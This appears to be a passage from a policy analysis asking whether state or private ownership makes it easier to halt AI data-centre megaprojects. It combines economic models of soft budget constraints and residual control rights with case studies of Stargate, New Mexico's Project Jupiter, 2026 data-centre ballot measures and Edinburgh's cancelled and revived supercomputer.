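The slow project in Dewatripont and Maskin's model hurts only its funder. We can extend the model by assuming that finishing the project also does *h* billion dollars of harm to people outside it, for example by making a serious accident more likely. The owner still gains $0.3 billion by finishing, before counting any of this harm. An owner who bears all of the harm therefore stops once *h* exceeds 0.3, while an owner who bears none of it continues however large *h* is.

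Most owners would bear some of it. Let *w* be the share of the harm that the owner takes into account, and *b* any extra benefit it gets from finishing, such as jobs. The owner then stops when

w × h > 0.3 + b.

These values are also invented:

| Owner | w | b | Stops when the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with plenty of cash | 0.1 | 0 | $3 billion |
| State that ignores the jobs | 0.5 | 0 | $0.6 billion |
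| State that values the jobs at $0.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.6 billion |
| The same state, when most of the victims are foreigners | 0.1 | 0.5 | $8 billion |

The table leaves out companies whose lenders refuse to pay for the second stage, since they would stop even if there were no harm. State ownership alone supports neither the lock-in claim nor the off-switch claim. It makes stopping easier if the state cares much more than a company would about the people at risk, and harder if the state mostly cares about jobs. A government can also raise *w* without taking ownership, by making companies legally liable for the harm they cause.

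### Projects that should have stopped earlier

Somebody inside a project usually knows it is in trouble before the funder does. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) examines how this affects research and innovation. Maskin and Xu set out the argument in stages. Suppose, for illustration, that research costs 1, development costs 2, and the result is worth 3.5 on average. Some projects are complete after these two stages, but others need another 2. The innovator knows which kind a project is after the research stage, but the investors don't.

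An expensive project should stop after the research stage, because it needs another 4 to produce something worth 3.5. If the innovator keeps quiet, the investors find out that the project is expensive only after development, when just 2 more would finish it. A state that controls all the money pays, because 3.5 is more than 2. The innovator expects this, so has no reason to stop earlier. Several independent investors would probably fail to agree on a rescue, so the innovator gives up after the research stage and the loss is only 1. An earlier paper by Qian and Xu, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, calls the state's problem "too-late-to stop".

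A state that can't stop bad projects later has to try harder to avoid starting them. It consults experts and holds committee meetings, so it delays good projects and sometimes rejects them. According to Maskin and Xu, this screening worked relatively well in the aerospace industry, where engineers understood the physics from the start, and badly in the Soviet computer industry, where the science was new.

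Engineers know a lot about buildings, cooling and power, so a ministry could competently judge a construction plan for an AI site. It would find it much harder to predict what a model trained there four years later could do. If Qian and Xu's argument applies to AI, state owners should be fairly good at rejecting bad building plans and poor at ending a training programme that has gone wrong.

The funders in these models would all rather not have started the bad project, but *White Elephants* (Robinson and Torvik, 2005) explains why a politician might choose a wasteful project on purpose. Voters in a region want lasting benefits, but they don't trust politicians' promises to provide them. If the incumbent starts a profitable project there, any successor would also finish it, so those voters gain nothing by keeping the incumbent in office. If the project loses money but pays local wages, only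 a politician who depends on the region will keep it going. The waste therefore gives those voters a reason to re-elect that politician.

Proof that such a site was losing money would therefore give the incumbent no reason to close it. A rival with different supporters would close it, which fits the earlier prediction that successors find it easier to reverse such projects. The theory probably fits data centres less well than factories, because a finished data centre employs few local people. But the staff of a state AI company, or a national supplier that depends on the company's orders, could play the same role as the region's voters.

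### Do public projects stop?

Local governments in Ghana never finished about a third of the infrastructure projects they started, though they generally completed the rest promptly. *Bricks-and-mortar institutions matter* (Williams, 2015) found this using a database of all the infrastructure projects, more than 14,000, that these governments undertook from 2011 to 2013. The database covers physical progress as well as finances.

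His later article, *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects* (2017), estimates that the unfinished projects used up nearly a fifth of all local government investment. It attributes them to a commitment problem among politicians with limited resources, who choose projects together but don't stick to those choices. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a commitment problem causes bad projects to be continued, whereas in Ghana it stops projects that politicians and voters both like. Money probably explains much of the difference, since the model's single bank can afford a second stage and Ghana's local governments often can't.

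The Ghanaian projects were mostly small ones, such as schools and latrines, and nobody left them unfinished because completing them seemed dangerous. They show that governments can abandon what they own, but they are much weaker evidence of whether governments would deliberately stop a valuable project. They also suggest that a public project that has been stuck for a long time may already be abandoned in practice, even if no minister has cancelled it.

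Public owners in rich countries abandon large projects too. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency owned by public utilities in the American north-west, planned five nuclear reactors in the 1970s and finished one. It had no national treasury to draw on. It gave up two of the reactors in 1982, when it could no longer raise the money, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the following year. Privately owned utilities also cancelled reactors in the same period.

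No study seems to have settled whether public or private owners cancel infrastructure projects more often. A fair comparison would need projects of similar size and risk at the same stage of construction, as well as plans that backers dropped before construction began. The World Bank's database of infrastructure projects with private investors in developing countries records cancellations but has no matching set of purely public projects. Williams's database covers only public projects.

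### The power to halt a site

The best argument for the off-switch claim comes from a theory of ownership. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Whoever owns an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control rights. The paper's main example is prisons. A private prison company can save money in any way its contract doesn't forbid, perhaps by hiring less experienced guards, without asking permission. A public prison manager needs the government's approval. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for public ownership is strongest where such savings would do serious damage and innovation matters little.

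A contract signed in 2025 can't list everything that might make a computing site dangerous in 2029. When a new danger appears, a state owner can order a halt, but if a company owns the site, the government may have to negotiate. Suppose a halt would cost the company $2 billion in profits and is worth $5 billion to the government. Any price between those figures would leave both better off, but the company can hold out for close to $5 billion. In an emergency, months of bargaining might do more harm than paying the high price.

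A government that closes its own site pays no compensation to a private owner, but it loses the value of the site, so taxpayers bear the cost either way. It may also have to settle with contractors, such as Oracle in Abu Dhabi. The main advantages of state ownership are that the government can act faster and no private owner can hold out.

The advantage is also larger for limiting construction than for limiting use. A government that orders a company to abandon a half-built site can expect the company to claim compensation. But it can often impose a general safety rule, such as a limit on training runs, on every operator without paying anyone, as it does with pollution limits.

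### When the state regulates itself

Rules for a state-owned project work only if the state follows them, and governments have a mixed record of obeying their own rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared American public and private facilities that do similar work under the same environmental laws. It used records from 2000 to 2011 for over 3,000 power plants and over 1,000 hospitals, and from 2010 to 2013 for over 4,200 water utilities, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015).

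Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to have committed high-priority violations. According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, public power plants and hospitals that broke the law were 20% less likely than private ones to be fined, though only 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction, and public water utilities in violation were 3% less likely than investor-owned ones to face formal enforcement.

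Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder to pay for compliance, because a company can often pass the cost on to customers while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A public agency also risks less by breaking the rules, since it has no shareholders to lose and rarely faces closure. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could not credibly threaten to shut down the Navy. Regulators may go easy on a public agency because they depend on its services or see its managers as fellow public servants, and because a fine falls on the public they are supposed to protect.

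Public bodies can also get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, resisted environmental laws that obstructed its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative rulings and court decisions, but eventually won an exemption through legislation.

The evidence is mixed. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference to drinking-water violations, although Konisky and Teodoro say that their analysis does contain several differences. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggest that managers of public wastewater plants may respond more strongly to regulators because money isn't their only motive. Konisky and Teodoro's comparison is also observational. Public facilities may do harder work, for instance because they serve people whom private firms won't,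 and this could account for some of the violations.

A state-owned AI site would probably create many of the same problems. A fine would move money from one public account to another. If hospitals and tax offices relied on the site, a regulator's threat to switch it off would be hard to believe. The regulator might also be junior to the minister who owned the site, or to the leader who had announced it.

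This evidence is compatible with Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's worry about private owners cutting corners, because they are concerned with decisions that no contract covers, while Konisky and Teodoro counted breaches of written rules. Private owners may well be better at obeying a written limit on training runs, and states better placed to deal with a danger that no rule covers. State ownership also seems to give a president or ruler more power and the regulator less. That is useful if the leader wants to stop the project, but if the leader announced the site and wants the project to continue, a weak regulator is unlikely to prevent it.

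### Mixed ownership

Many AI megaprojects are partly public and partly private. Maskin summarises a model by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny that separates a state's share of an enterprise's profits from its right to decide what the enterprise does. A state can have a large share of the profits and no control over decisions, or the reverse.

Suppose limiting what a site may run would reduce its profits by $10 billion, and the government values the limit at $12 billion. The managers control the site, so the government must compensate the private owners for their share of the loss. Each dollar of compensation costs the government $1.50, because taxes do economic damage and paying AI companies to do less is unpopular.

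| State's share of profits | State's own lost profit | Cost of compensating private owners | Total cost | Does the government pay for the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $15 billion | $15 billion | No |
| 20% | $2 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion | No |
| 80% | $8 billion | $3 billion | $11 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, the government pays for the limit only if its share is above 60%. If a dollar of compensation cost exactly a dollar, the total would be $10 billion in every row and the state's share would make no difference.

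The model leaves out the option of imposing the limit by law without compensation. A government with no stake would then lose no profit, while one with a 20% stake would lose $2 billion and one with an 80% stake would lose $8 billion. A profit share therefore makes a negotiated limit cheaper for the government but a legislated one more expensive. A small minority stake without control may be the worst arrangement for restraint, because it barely helps in the negotiation and gives the finance ministry a reason to oppose the law.

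Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, usually have money and influence, so they resemble the single bank that can always afford another stage. But a fund that can invest anywhere in the world might be stricter than a ministry whose only job is to build one site. Maskin and Xu describe work by Berglöf and Roland showing that a funder with good alternatives has less reason to rescue a bad project, because the same money would earn more elsewhere. This applies only while the fund is seeking returns. If a ruler wants it to build the site for prestige, or if it's unclear whether the company is public or private, as with G42, the alternatives may not matter much.

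Outside investors could make a state fund stricter too. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Huang and Xu in which independent financiers, each with private information, can't agree on how to continue a troubled project and so abandon it. A state fund might therefore find it harder to rescue a site it half owned alongside two foreign investors than one it owned completely.

A government can also contribute land or electricity without owning any of the computers. It has the most bargaining power before construction, when it can add a right to suspend certain uses to the lease or power contract. Investors may reject such terms, and governments sometimes have to relax their demands, as South Korea did with the public stake in its national computing centre. Once the site is running, cutting off the power would stop hospital records and weather forecasts along with a dangerous training run, so few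 governments would want to use that threat.

With guaranteed purchases, the state signs an offtake agreement as a customer, as Fluidstack did at Lake Mariner. If the state commits to $1 billion a year for ten years and wants to leave after three, it may still owe $7 billion for computers it isn't using. It can decide what to run on the capacity it rents, but it has no automatic say over the rest of the site. Because the building carries someone else's name, voters may not know about the government's long commitment.

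Some proposals would use shared ownership to make restraint easier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs through a public-private partnership, and argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to technology companies or a single state. The proposal has no record to judge it by, and Konisky and Teodoro's results give reason to doubt that the governments would regulate their own AI systems strictly. Having several governments might help if each could refuse to continue.

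Belfield also describes how governments could exert control without ownership. They could allow companies to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accepted oversight, which might later include risk assessments before large training runs and audits of data centres. A country that exports the chips could set similar conditions for a site owned by a foreign state, whose own regulator might be too weak to impose them.

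## The United States: Stargate, announced by a president and owned by companies

Companies own Stargate, but President Donald Trump announced it on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. A photograph in Nolan's *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (2025) shows him standing in the Roosevelt Room of the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Trump called the project "a resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* (2025).

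OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in computing sites for OpenAI, starting immediately with $100 billion. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. MGX, the shareholder closest to a state owner, was foreign. The partners were still finalising "definitive agreements", so most of the $500 billion had been announced but not yet committed.

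Construction was already under way in Texas when Trump announced Stargate. The site was probably Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project*. Ellison told the press conference that ten data centres were under construction. PC Gamer's *Stargate is now a real thing* notes that the partners saved the announcement for Trump's first week. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose the date to benefit from the political publicity. The timing let Trump claim credit for work that others had begun, and gave OpenAI a presidential endorsement before it had finished the plan's contracts.

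The federal government has helped mostly by granting permissions. At the launch Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies generate enough electricity. In July 2025 he signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and open federal land to them. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency exempted data centre power plants from its Acid Rain Program, a set of air quality rules, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback*. These measures apply to the whole industry, and none of them puts federal money at risk if Stargate fails.

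Within days of Stargate's launch, Elon Musk claimed that the partners didn't have the money, and Trump answered that the government wasn't putting any up. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, then quickly withdrew the remark, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Governments often break such promises once they have paid for half of a project, but this one is easier to believe because others paid for the first stage.

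### Ten gigawatts on paper

The partners planned up to ten gigawatts of new capacity, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Data Center Knowledge. That is roughly in line with the $500 billion budget, which would buy about 11 gigawatts at Epoch AI's typical cost. Abilene, at about $32 billion, is about 6% of that budget.

By July 2026 the first buildings at Abilene were running. Crusoe had built them unusually fast, but bad weather had interrupted their power supply. OpenAI and Oracle had trimmed the site's planned expansion because of financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. Microsoft took on further facilities there through its own deal with Crusoe. New campuses had followed in Wisconsin, Ohio and New Mexico, but plans in Britain and Norway had gone badly.

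Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, owned by Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Abilene, Stargate's flagship, must have been running on less than that, so it supplied under a tenth of the promised ten gigawatts. The four years don't run out until January 2029, so nobody has broken the promise yet.

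| Site | What the backers promised | Condition when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Abilene, Texas** | The flagship, at about $32 billion | First buildings running, expansion trimmed (July 2026) |
| **Project Jupiter, New Mexico** | 2.5 gigawatts and up to $165 billion | Buildings up but without power (November 2026) |
| **OpenAI's Ohio campus** | A site with its own $33 billion power plant | Not yet open (August 2026) |

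### Project Jupiter

Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus in Doña Ana County, close to the Mexican border. Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing the site, and Oracle will rent it to host OpenAI's systems, according to Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

State and local politicians made most of the early promises. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham signed a memorandum of understanding with BorderPlex in February 2025, and that September the county's commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). In New Mexico, a county that issues such bonds usually takes formal title to the property and leases it to the company, which repays the bonds and saves on property tax. A public body may therefore formally own part of Jupiter,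 but it probably lacks the power to halt the project.

The legislature helped too, partly without realising it. Late in the 2025 session it passed an amendment that let qualifying microgrids, which are small independent power systems, operate without state regulation if they were 20 megawatts or larger and did not sell power to a utility. Kristina Ortez, a co-author of the wider bill, believed the amendment would help hospitals, schools and fire departments. She said she felt "hoodwinked" when she learned what it allowed (Guzman, 2026, *How a law to allow microgrids made way for a massive data center*). A lobbyist for BorderPlex had told legislators that the original proposal would give investors enough legal certainty to spend $5 billion, and the county later approved bonds for 33 times that amount.

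The plan also needed approval from officials who hadn't made any of these promises. Jupiter's power plant would run on gas from an 18-mile pipeline called Green Chile, which needs to cross state trust land. The elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route in March 2026. On 15 July she rejected a request to reconsider, as Schulz (2026) reports in *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*. She wrote that the pipeline offered "no significant benefits for state lands" and called the burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources "extreme". In August the pipeline company postponed the opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027.

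Her refusal may not be final. The pipeline also needs approval from a federal commission, whose staff concluded that the environmental effects would not be significant, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. Twelve other states want it approved, but New Mexico's attorney general called the federal review "inadequate" (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). If the commission approves the pipeline, the company may be able to take the land anyway, because the Supreme Court held in a 2021 case from New Jersey that companies building federally approved pipelines can use eminent domain against a state.

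Jupiter also needs an air quality permit for its power plant, and New Mexico has not yet decided whether to grant it. The state's supreme court paused the permit process on 23 August after environmental groups complained of unfair procedure, then unanimously let it resume on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The state then published emails about new modelling, which showed pollutant concentrations about twice as high as the developers had estimated. In October, Oracle announced a redesign to cut the plant's greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million tons a year to 5.7 million (Source NM, 2026, *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions*).

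The redesign caused another delay. The state's lawyers complained that such late revisions left the application "not ready for primetime". On 3 November the state and the developers jointly asked to drop the public hearing they had planned for December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). A new hearing will probably not take place until 2027.

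Construction went on regardless. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) describes a reporters' tour in October, when more than 4,000 people were working on the site but nobody had started on the microgrid. Each finished building makes the project more expensive to abandon, though most of the cost is in the chips, which the owners may not have ordered yet.

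### What the force majeure notice means

In September 2026, Oracle sent Jupiter's developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract from some of its duties when events outside its control interfere. Oracle wants protection from paying rent if delays push back the planned 2028 opening, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

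Suppose the rent were $1 billion a year and the power arrived a year late. Without the clause's protection, Oracle would pay $1 billion for buildings it couldn't use. If the clause applied, the developer would lose that year's rent and might struggle to repay its lenders. Sending a notice doesn't settle whether the clause applies, because the developer could argue that a slow permit is an ordinary business risk.

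The notice is about who pays for a delay. Oracle hasn't cancelled anything, and it said that the notice was not an exit and that both sides remained aligned. The notice had nothing to do with safety, but it could make restraint slightly easier, because a tenant that doesn't owe rent on a building it can't use yet has less reason to fight for a quick permit. The developer's lenders would have more reason to worry, and they might scrutinize the next site more closely before financing it.

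A bigger threat to Jupiter is the next governor. Deb Haaland has said she will sign an order on her first day pausing large data centre development, to give the legislature time to write rules. She belongs to the same party as Lujan Grisham but didn't sign the memorandum, so the case fits the earlier prediction that successors can reverse a project more easily than the leaders who announced it. It isn't a clean test, though, because many elected officials who had been in office all along also soured on Jupiter as people worried about water and pollution, and it isn't yet clear whether Haaland's pause would cover buildings already standing.

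### Trump on slowing down

Trump spent August 2026 defending data centres while his party's candidates avoided them. At a White House event he said that if he were a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" one for the jobs and taxes. *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm was warning that anger over the sites could lose the party a seat. In a radio interview broadcast on 23 August, Trump said that communities that turned data centres away were making a mistake. By the end of the month he had a slogan, *'Let Data Reign'* (ABC News, 2026).

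In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, although several AI executives were urging caution and OpenAI had paused some of its training.

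On the same day, 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is the closest he has come to endorsing limits on how AI is used, and the companies decide how strict those limits are. Oracle and SoftBank, two of Stargate's main backers, did not sign it.

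On 21 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, Trump made some concessions in a post that "mandated" that large new data centres make their own electricity and urged companies to pay "dividends" to the towns that host them. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* (2026) points out that other Republicans had wanted something like this for months. The post has no legal force, and the electricity requirement might not work smoothly even as a law. Jupiter's developers are already trying to do what it asks, but their buildings are dark because the power plant needs a permit and a pipeline.

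Trump didn't retreat further after the election. On 6 November he wrote that he stood "one hundred percent" behind super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the wealth it offered, according to the Czech report *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* (Lidovky.cz). On 20 November he told Americans to make data centres "pay your community, but don't shut them off", as *Trump says he plans to penalize US tech companies* (Associated Press, 2026) reports. He also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, a plan he hadn't yet mentioned to his own staff. Between August and November he changed his position on who should pay for the sites, but he still wanted them built.

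### A governor and some voters who said stop

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, where Abilene is located, had encouraged data centres to come to the state. In the summer of 2026 he paused new grid connections for data centres during an energy audit, citing the grid's reliability, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by the advocacy group More Perfect Union. In late August he told an interviewer that data centre operators had "basically dug their own grave". New York had already imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centre construction in July.

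Abbott had a respectable excuse for changing his position, because he had new information about the grid, and he blamed the companies. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium. The pause is unlikely to have turned voters against him, since they chose somebody who wanted a stricter one. Some may have resented his earlier support for the industry, or thought he changed his mind too late. Democrats also did well across the country that day, so he might have lost whatever he had done about data centres.

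Voters rejected data centres more directly on local ballots. On 3 November, 40 of 41 local measures in ten states went in favour of new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers' counts differ slightly. For the whole year, Ballotpedia found that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits, as reported in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. More votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

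Many of the successful measures apply only to sites above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it describes them as bans or halts to every planned facility. Some are much tougher, such as a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) notes. Despite that article's title, the votes were local and no state imposed a ban.

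These were also places where someone had cared enough to force a vote, and citizens had started more than half the measures. Slade and colleagues count only about 266,000 votes on local moratoriums, 77% of them for restrictions. Still, wider polls found similar views. About three-quarters of midterm voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, and in a summer survey around six in ten Americans supported limiting how many data centres companies can build, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, another Associated Press report.

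The measures will affect already approved sites much less. State law often gives developers vested rights, so later rules can't revoke permissions they already have. National Law Review adds that limits on new sites could make existing ones more valuable, because they will face less competition and can charge higher rents. The owners of a finished campus like Abilene might even gain from the measures.

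### Is it prestige?

Trump kept promoting something that most voters disliked, in an election year and against his party's advice. Prestige is one possible reason. He has vowed to make America the "AI capital of the world", the kind of all-or-nothing title that tends to bring prestige. But there are at least four other possible explanations.

Trump's own explanation is that America needs data centres to win the AI race with China, and in November he warned that a backlash against them could put the country behind. That would explain why the remarks quoted above defend data centres in general and not Stargate, since a race depends on the country's total computing power. It doesn't explain the threatened tax very well, because a site that an American company runs in a friendly country would still help America compete. Trump had visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 to help unveil such a site.

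Economic growth explains the tax better. Trump compared building data centres abroad to the loss of chip manufacturing, and he mentions jobs or tax revenue nearly every time he defends the sites. Deutscher reports that OpenAI expects its Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years but only about 2,500 permanent ones. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so he will see mostly the construction jobs.

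Donors had a lot of money at stake. Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the midterms, according to Capital B, and he builds data centres himself. This could help explain Trump's general friendliness to the industry, but it can't explain why Trump promoted Stargate while Musk was publicly ridiculing it. The October demands would also cost the companies money if enforced.

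Another factor is Trump's dislike of AI regulation, which predates Stargate. He revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, the day before he launched Stargate, so fear of embarrassment over the project can't have caused that decision. He isn't against every kind of government interference, as the tax threat shows, but he has consistently opposed rules that would slow AI down.

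Prestige is hard to separate from the race with China, because both countries want to be seen to lead. A better test would compare two troubled sites of similar size, one that the president had announced and one that he had never mentioned. If he rescued only the first, prestige would be a good explanation. Trump had a chance to make such a rescue when the expansion at Abilene was trimmed, but ServerNews mentions Microsoft taking extra space there and no help from Washington. He would probably have resisted limits on AI in 2026 even if he had never announced Stargate. The announcement may have strengthened that resistance, but there is little sign that it did so by much.

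### Who pays when a site is late

There is no visible sign that voters punished Trump for Stargate's delays, the smaller expansion at Abilene or the lack of electricity at Jupiter. Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, and data centres probably contributed, but the complaint was that he wanted too many of them. Lidovky.cz reports that analysts also blamed the conflict with Iran and the price of fuel. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), a professor whose university had polled Ohioans about data centres cautioned against reading the results too simply.

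Under the earlier condition, a leader stops when H > M + (1 − e) × A. If voters dislike the sites, backing down gains approval, so A becomes negative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Trump sees a small political benefit in avoiding harm (H = 1), expects to lose a little from stopping through wasted money and disputes with the companies (M = 1), and would gain three points of approval by reversing (A = −3), with no excuse needed (e = 0). The right-hand side is −2, so he should stop. He didn't, so the condition must leave out something he values at more than three points, such as growth, the race with China or his own conviction that data centres are good. He also can't run for president again, which makes lost approval less of a threat. After the election he wrote that Republicans would have won easily with his name on the ballot, so he may not have taken the result as a judgement on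 himself.

The president could probably let a private site fail. If Jupiter collapsed, he could blame a land commissioner, a state agency, the developers, Oracle or the governor, and he could truthfully say that the federal government had put no money in. The collapse of the whole Stargate programme would be much harder to dismiss, because it could frighten the stock market and news reports would carry the photograph from the Roosevelt Room.

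Private ownership also allowed a land commissioner, a governor and the voters of small Ohio towns to obstruct buildings, even though none of them had announced the project. Their powers cover land, air, water and electricity, but not what OpenAI trains in the buildings already running at Abilene. Federal property doesn't generally need local zoning approval, so a federally owned Stargate could have gone ahead despite many of the November ballots, but a president could have stopped it with an order.

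## Britain: a public supercomputer cancelled and revived, and private sites that stalled

British ministers have already used the kind of power that a president would have over a federally owned Stargate. They cancelled a public supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024 and revived it ten months later. In 2025 the same Labour government promoted two privately owned sites, Stargate UK in the north-east of England and a data centre at Loughton in Essex. Both stalled in 2026 when American companies pulled back. None of these reversals was related to AI safety, but they show who can stop each kind of project and that stopping costs little before the chips arrive.

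### Cancelled in Edinburgh

In 2023 the Conservative government promised £800 million for an "exascale" computer in Edinburgh, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. That was about 50 times as many as the UK's fastest computer could do. Scientists wanted it for climate research and drug discovery as well as AI. The budget was small by American standards, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the Abilene site.

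Labour won the general election in July 2024 and cancelled the computer a month later, along with a £500 million fund for AI research computing. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had just accused the Conservatives of leaving a £22 billion hole in the public finances. According to Times Higher Education, the science department justified the cancellation by citing "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". On that account, the Conservatives had announced the machine without committing the money for it. *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project* (Villegas, 2025) describes MPs from the two parties repeatedly clashing over who was to blame, with the Conservatives denying that they were. Both parties evidently wanted to avoid the blame, so the cancellation probably lost at least one of them a little approval.

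Cancelling the computer cost little, though. The only loss anyone seems to have quantified is the £31 million facility the university had already built to house it, about 4% of the promised £800 million. That loss fell initially on the university, not on the ministers who made the decision.

John Womersley, a former head of one of the government's research councils who was by then a special adviser at Edinburgh, said Britain had stayed out of the European Union's exascale project because it expected to have a whole machine to itself, so the cancellation left it with neither. He said people at Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but had expected the project to go ahead. He compared the decision to Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the Birmingham to Manchester section of the HS2 railway, and complained that the Treasury was running the government.

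Womersley was hardly neutral, but he also gave ministers an argument they hadn't used. He said that ten times as many scientific problems need a tenth of the cancelled computer's power, so putting too much of the money into the biggest machine would be a mistake. The government could have bought a smaller computer, but it chose to buy none and later changed its mind.

### Revived by the same government

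On 11 June 2025, Reeves's Spending Review gave the Edinburgh supercomputer up to £750 million. Ministers talked about new medicines, economic growth and Scotland's part in the industrial revolution, and didn't say that the cancellation had been a mistake. They didn't have to, because Labour had blamed the cancellation on a lack of money, which the Treasury had now provided.

Regional politics may have helped. *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025), published by EPCC, the university's own computing centre, claimed that the decision would protect jobs Scotland might otherwise have lost. A Scottish Parliament election was also due the following May.

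EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) reports that builders started work in June 2026 and gives autumn 2027 as the completion date. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funding agency, owns the supercomputer, and the university hosts it. The machine should still be about 50 times as powerful as the current national supercomputer. It is unclear whether the new building, about the size of a supermarket, replaces the £31 million facility or extends it.

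The Edinburgh supercomputer got a later deadline and a new name (ministers now call it the National Supercomputer), as the lock-in claim predicts, although it got slightly less money rather than more. However, ministers had first cancelled it without passing a law or negotiating with an owner, as the off-switch claim predicts, and they revived it just as easily. If a government halted a public site for safety reasons, the same ministers could lift the halt within a year for the sake of growth or jobs.

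The government would probably find it harder to cancel the supercomputer a second time. By 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was describing it as "sovereign computing power" that Britain needed to stay in control of its future. An unfunded research project is easier for a minister to cut than one the government has tied to national independence. The builders also now have contracts.

### Stargate UK

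OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, the week Donald Trump came to Britain on a state visit and signed a technology partnership with the prime minister, Keir Starmer. OpenAI's partners were Nvidia and Nscale, a British data centre company. The only site they named was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) commits the company to very little. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, with the potential for 31,000 over time. Unlike Lake Mariner's tenant, it had not signed an offtake agreement. Its July 2025 memorandum with the British government wasn't binding either.

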